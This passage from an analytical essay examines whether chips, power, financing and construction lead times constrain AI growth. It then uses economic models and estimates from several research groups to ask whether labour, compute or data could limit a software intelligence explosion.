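A data-centre project can still fail when it has chips and power. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, reports that Digital Gateway, a Virginia data-centre project planned by Blackstone-owned QTS, was cancelled, and argues that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips. Developers cannot resolve community opposition by placing an order and waiting for delivery, as they can with a shortage of transformers. They can look for sites elsewhere, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract them. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, identifies a shortage of skilled construction workers as another constraint.

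Financing became a concern as spending grew. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected a further 75% rise in 2026, too much for them to fund from their own balance sheets. The Information presents capital as the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. It published the claim alongside a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips. Such companies have to raise large sums before they earn any rent, so their experience may not be typical.

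Epoch AI reaches the opposite conclusion in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), using Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as its test case. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the programme, much of it arranged before revenue surged. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that $30 billion carries 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise carries 8.5%.

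Lenders accepted the unprotected part, which is good evidence that money was not Anthropic's immediate limit. It is weaker evidence about firms without a rich supplier backing them. Guarantees may also run short. Broadcom's exposure on this deal, which covers a little over 1 GW, could reach $29 billion, and the partners want to finance more than 20 GW by 2028.

### What a single bottleneck leaves out

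*AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that by October 2026 analysts at an industry forum were listing power, construction speed, immature technology and funding together as constraints. A calculator that Stanford uses for teaching instead assumes that total supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. By default, chip production grows by 45% a year, networking by 35%, memory bandwidth by 28% and energy by 15%, so supply grows by 15%. If a student raises energy growth to 50%, memory bandwidth becomes the bottleneck and supply grows by 28%.

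The min formula for the factory compared capacities, whereas this one compares growth rates, and the slowest-growing input is not always the scarcest. Suppose a region has enough chips to fill 20 GW of data centres and enough power for 30 GW. At Stanford's rates, it can run 29 GW after one year, a rise of 45%, because chips are still the limit. After two years it has chips for 42 GW but power for just under 40 GW, so electricity becomes the limit. Growth slows to 15% only in the third year, although the calculator would have shown energy as the bottleneck from the start.

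The rates also measure different things, since those for memory and networking describe how fast the technology improves, not how much of it factories produce. Hardware also becomes more energy-efficient, by roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so 15% more power could run about 61% more computation. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power in fact tripled in 2025.

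Stanford calls the model "a pedagogical toy" and says it leaves out, among other things, how inputs depend on one another and how energy limits vary by region. The regional differences are large. China can add power faster than the United States, but Epoch thinks it has too few good AI chips to take full advantage of it. Even firms in one country can face different limits. In spring 2026 Anthropic was so short of computing capacity that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). It then agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data centre, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s.

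### More from the same chips and power

Goldratt's advice to exploit a constraint before elevating it also applies to power grids. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand peaks. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024. According to a Duke University report described by the Council on Foreign Relations, US grids could take on roughly 100 GW of new demand without new power plants or lines if data centres used less power at peak times. Epoch cites an estimate that cutting data centres' annual consumption by 0.25% would make room for 76 GW, but warns that such figures may be optimistic.

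If the estimate is even roughly right, the trade is very good, because a data centre that opens a year early gains a full year of output and loses a quarter of one per cent of its output in each year it runs. Faster installation helps in the same way. On Epoch's figures, cutting the delay between sale and use from six months to three would have meant the equivalent of another 4 million H100s in use at the end of 2025.

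AI companies also save computing power when answering questions. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to a model that can answer at once. The IEA finds that hardware and software improvements together have cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year. Total energy use still rises because people use AI more and for more demanding tasks. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. The next section covers whether better algorithms can make up for scarce computing power in AI research.

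### Growth with longer lead times

Even if firms can relieve every limit, growth may slow because the remedies take longer at larger scales. Epoch AI made this argument in 2025, with the following estimates:

| What the firm must do | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
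| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Epoch expects investors to proceed in stages, because returns are uncertain and a mistake at this scale would be ruinous. Investors can't see what a stage earns until it is running, so longer lead times mean longer waits between stages. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would have reached $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch moves the date to about 2035 after adjusting for lead times.

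A simple calculation gives nearly the same delay. Suppose that OpenAI multiplies its stock by 2.2 in each round, starts each round only when the last is complete, and finishes the first in a year. Suppose also that a tenfold increase adds a year to the time a round takes. On a logarithmic scale 2.2 is about a third of the way to ten, so each round takes about a third of a year longer than the one before: 1.3 years for the second, 1.7 for the third and so on. Reaching $1 trillion takes a little over five rounds, or 9.3 years instead of the 5.3 it would take if every round lasted a year. Epoch concedes that a tenfold increase might add only four months, which would reduce the delay from four years to little more than one.

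Contrary to the argument, investors have not waited so far. Anthropic's lenders committed before its revenue surged, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the previous year's figure. Builders have also sometimes beaten the usual lead times. xAI finished its first Memphis data centre in 122 days.

But OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which is quicker than building factories. They had perhaps 15–20% of the chips in use at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that their share could reach about 80% within five years if their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples. After that, they could grow little faster than the industry as a whole, and the time it takes to build chip factories and power plants would limit them directly.

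New capacity takes years to build, so relief from a bottleneck comes late. The IEA thinks that bottlenecks have made the fastest near-term growth less likely, but that investment in relieving them could allow higher electricity use after 2030. Tunguz expects new transformer, memory and turbine plants to start delivering in 2027 and 2028. If AI revenue has disappointed by then, the new capacity will arrive just as demand falls short.

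## Labour, compute and data in automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use their AI systems to develop the next ones. If better systems speed up the software research that improves them, progress could accelerate even on the same chips. Such acceleration without matching growth in hardware is called a software intelligence explosion. New data centres and chip factories take years to build, so economists who model one usually hold the number of chips fixed. They then ask whether a shortage of human labour, computing power or data would stop the acceleration.

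### Weak links

A task is a weak link if its slowness limits total output, however fast the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a model of economic growth on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had stopped automating further tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but slowly improving human labour would have limited overall productivity.

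Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once the last tasks that limit output are automated. These numbers are rough, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

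Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same reasoning to AI research. Suppose that AI can do a share α of research tasks and that AI labour is unlimited. Research capacity still cannot exceed

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far more work on one task can make up for less on another, and here it is below 1.

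If AI does 90% of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the other 10%, so each remaining task gets ten times as much human labour. With σ = 0, tasks cannot substitute for one another, and the cap is 10L. With σ = 0.5, abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work, and the cap is 100L.

The cap also rises as AI takes over more tasks. At α = 0.99, it is 100L if σ = 0 and 10,000L if σ = 0.5. Weak links therefore give strong reason to expect a limit if some tasks remain hard to automate for a long time, but much less reason if the remaining tasks are automated in quick succession. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

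Nobody has a good measure of α. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Repeating the ratings would show how fast the human share is shrinking.

### From doing to checking

Checking what AI produces may be a lasting weak link. Suppose a job used to take a researcher ten hours, and an AI system now does it almost instantly but the researcher needs an hour to check the result. The researcher can then complete at most ten times as many jobs as before. Extra AI labour beyond that only lengthens the queue of unchecked results, much as extra parts piled up in front of Alex Rogo's NCX-10.

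But AI can do some of the checking too. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), people who build AI systems increasingly use AI to write tests and check code. This works best where a test needs few resources and gives a clear result, such as whether a program runs faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore expect AI to help more with making models cheaper to run than with designing new model architectures, which take more resources to evaluate.

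Uneven help of this kind may speed up progress only briefly. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model. If AI reduces one process's use to almost nothing, the total falls by about half, and further gains have to come from the other process.

Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate than checking code. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. AI is getting better at these choices too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

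Carrying out research is a harder test than choosing between options. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. In one study they cite, reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. Another found weaknesses in AI's judgement of what was worth pursuing and in how it carried out the work.

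*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that many evaluations cover only narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. Good results on optimisation problems may therefore overstate the share of research that AI can do.

### The supply of AI researchers

Assuming unlimited AI labour helped to find the cap on human work, but the number of chips limits how many AI researchers can run. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 900 more. In Tadepalli's model, its research capacity cannot exceed that of 1,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do. Automating another task divides the same AI labour among more tasks.

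An explosion in this model therefore requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks and to run on less compute, so that the same chips supply more AI labour. Each kind of progress must outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Tadepalli estimates the pace of automation from the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. The estimate assumes a model can do every task shorter than some limit. This probably overstates what AI can do, since choosing a hypothesis can take a few minutes and still be hard.

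On these figures, automation is comfortably fast enough, while efficiency gains are close to the threshold. Each year, the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. This implies that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and AI must become twice as efficient to sustain the next doubling.

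Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. An explosion followed in 49% of cases, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and calculate that each extra point would need to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. This is below the threshold, and the engineers probably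 overstated the gain, so the feedback does not yet look strong enough, although it appears to be strengthening.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a tenfold estimate. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they observe. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI systems rose a hundredfold in six months.

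### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to try out their ideas. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of experiments, the researchers might have little to do but wait. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a standard formula from economics,

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

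Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, and L now stands for all research labour, human and artificial. α is the weight on compute, not the share of tasks that AI can do. ρ expresses substitution on a different scale from σ, with ρ = 1 − 1/σ. Progress has no ceiling when ρ = 0, but it has one when ρ is below 0. As ρ approaches negative infinity, output comes to depend only on the scarcer input, as in the min formula for the factory.

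With both inputs starting at 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives these results when labour grows and compute does not:

| ρ | Equivalent σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

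Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling using an estimate from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Forethought replies that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and that they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers could also get more from each experiment by designing it better, running it at a smaller scale or stopping it early, options with no obvious equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

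Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It concludes that compute would probably not stop an explosion early on, but might once software had improved by several factors of ten. The table partly supports this. With ten times the labour, the pace is almost the same whether ρ is −0.2 or 0, but with a thousand times the labour, it differs threefold.

History also gives a reason to doubt that the ceiling is low. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by three or four. If ρ is −0.4 and the two inputs matter equally today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that 10% more research labour would have sped up progress by only about 0.25%. That is hard to believe, because new ideas seemed to matter a great deal at the time.

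Compute became far cheaper over those years while wages rose, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the two were poor substitutes. The change in the ratio therefore proves little by itself. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly the ratio responds to relative prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour and firms use five times as much per researcher, σ is about 0.7. If they use twenty times as much, it is about 1.3.

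Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this response at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 annual observations from 2014 to 2024. With compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. With this input, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

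The two estimates point in opposite directions, and neither is secure. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixed the number of large experiments a firm could run, which was the input whose effect they wanted to measure. The other estimate, 2.58, fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. That would suggest complements, but it is too close to 1 to tell.

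Forethought doubts that large experiments are essential. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago. Yet algorithms have kept improving. This is evidence against a hard limit, but a single company may have been able to keep running as many of these experiments by spending more.

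Even if compute and labour are complements, a large burst of progress remains possible. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs (σ) is below 1, progress could accelerate without end only if ideas became easier to find over time, which they consider implausible. Even without that, progress could become many times faster before levelling off, for example at ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83).

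### Training runs

A better algorithm may need a larger training run before it brings much benefit. Researchers usually assume that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic gains were greater at large scales. In the extreme case they describe, algorithmic improvements stop helping once training compute becomes the limit.

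Algorithms might have improved more slowly without growing training runs, a possibility Forethought regards as a serious threat to its own forecasts. If they would have improved only half as fast, the return on software research is half as large as it appears. By one published estimate, efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of cumulative research. Halving that to 0.6 would put it below 1, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down instead of accelerating.

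Final training runs use only a small part of companies' research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of this compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments, and they list similar estimates for Chinese companies. Whitfill and Wu had assumed nearly the reverse, which shows how poor the data are. Final runs can still be important despite their small share, because an algorithm found in experiments that use little compute may need a large run to yield its benefit.

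Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay raises the question of how far progress depends on any single training run.

If pretraining is the step that limits Anthropic's progress, that progress slips by the full six weeks. The delay is shorter if its researchers can keep improving algorithms in the meantime. The field as a whole may be delayed even less, since Amodei notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

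Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested a related measure, a rule that companies wait 60 days before using a new AI model for their own research. In their simulation, which used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the rule delayed superintelligence by about four months. The delay was modest because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly less capable. Using an older AI model might also reduce the effect of a six-week delay to pretraining, but it would help less the longer the delay lasted.

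### Data

AI models have improved partly by training on more and better data, much of it from people. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It considers the quantity and quality of the data, and whether the data covers the necessary skills.

The quantity of data looks like the least serious constraint. Software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. An intelligence explosion driven by software progress therefore does not need an ever-growing supply of data.

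Data quality is harder to keep improving. Companies now filter out poor text and pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, but once AI surpasses the experts, AI will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Forethought expects this to take more effort but thinks it is feasible, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Data quality matters more if it drove much of past progress, and Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher's view that it drove most of it.

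When AI invents a new technique, models have little data from which to learn about it. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, from millions of articles and programs, but a technique invented last week has no such literature. AI could generate examples, but current models need far more of them than a person does. Models might therefore match human researchers on familiar methods but do worse than them on methods that AI had recently invented.

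Forethought's claim that progress would still accelerate depends on missing data slowing every stage by about the same factor. Suppose that successive improvements would otherwise have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If missing data multiplies each time by 1.5, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the last. If the factor instead doubled at every stage, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, each improvement would take 18 months.

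The faster the time per doubling of efficiency shrinks, the more the handicap could grow without ending the explosion. On Tadepalli's central estimate, when efficiency is the limit, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by 5% with each doubling would end the acceleration.

The handicap would shrink if AI could master a new technique from a few examples, as people can, and Forethought expects this to happen late in an explosion. It would grow if each new technique built on earlier ones that AI also understood poorly, or if the quality of new data became harder to judge. A constant handicap is most plausible for code and mathematics, where tests can easily catch errors at any level of difficulty, and least plausible for judgements about which research is worth doing.

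Data could be a greater obstacle before an intelligence explosion begins. Forethought thinks that a lack of examples of research judgement might significantly delay the automation of AI research. After the explosion, AI would still need to learn the details of other jobs. Forethought calculates that a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience in one occupation. Companies may refuse to share such records because this would also help train their competitors' AI.
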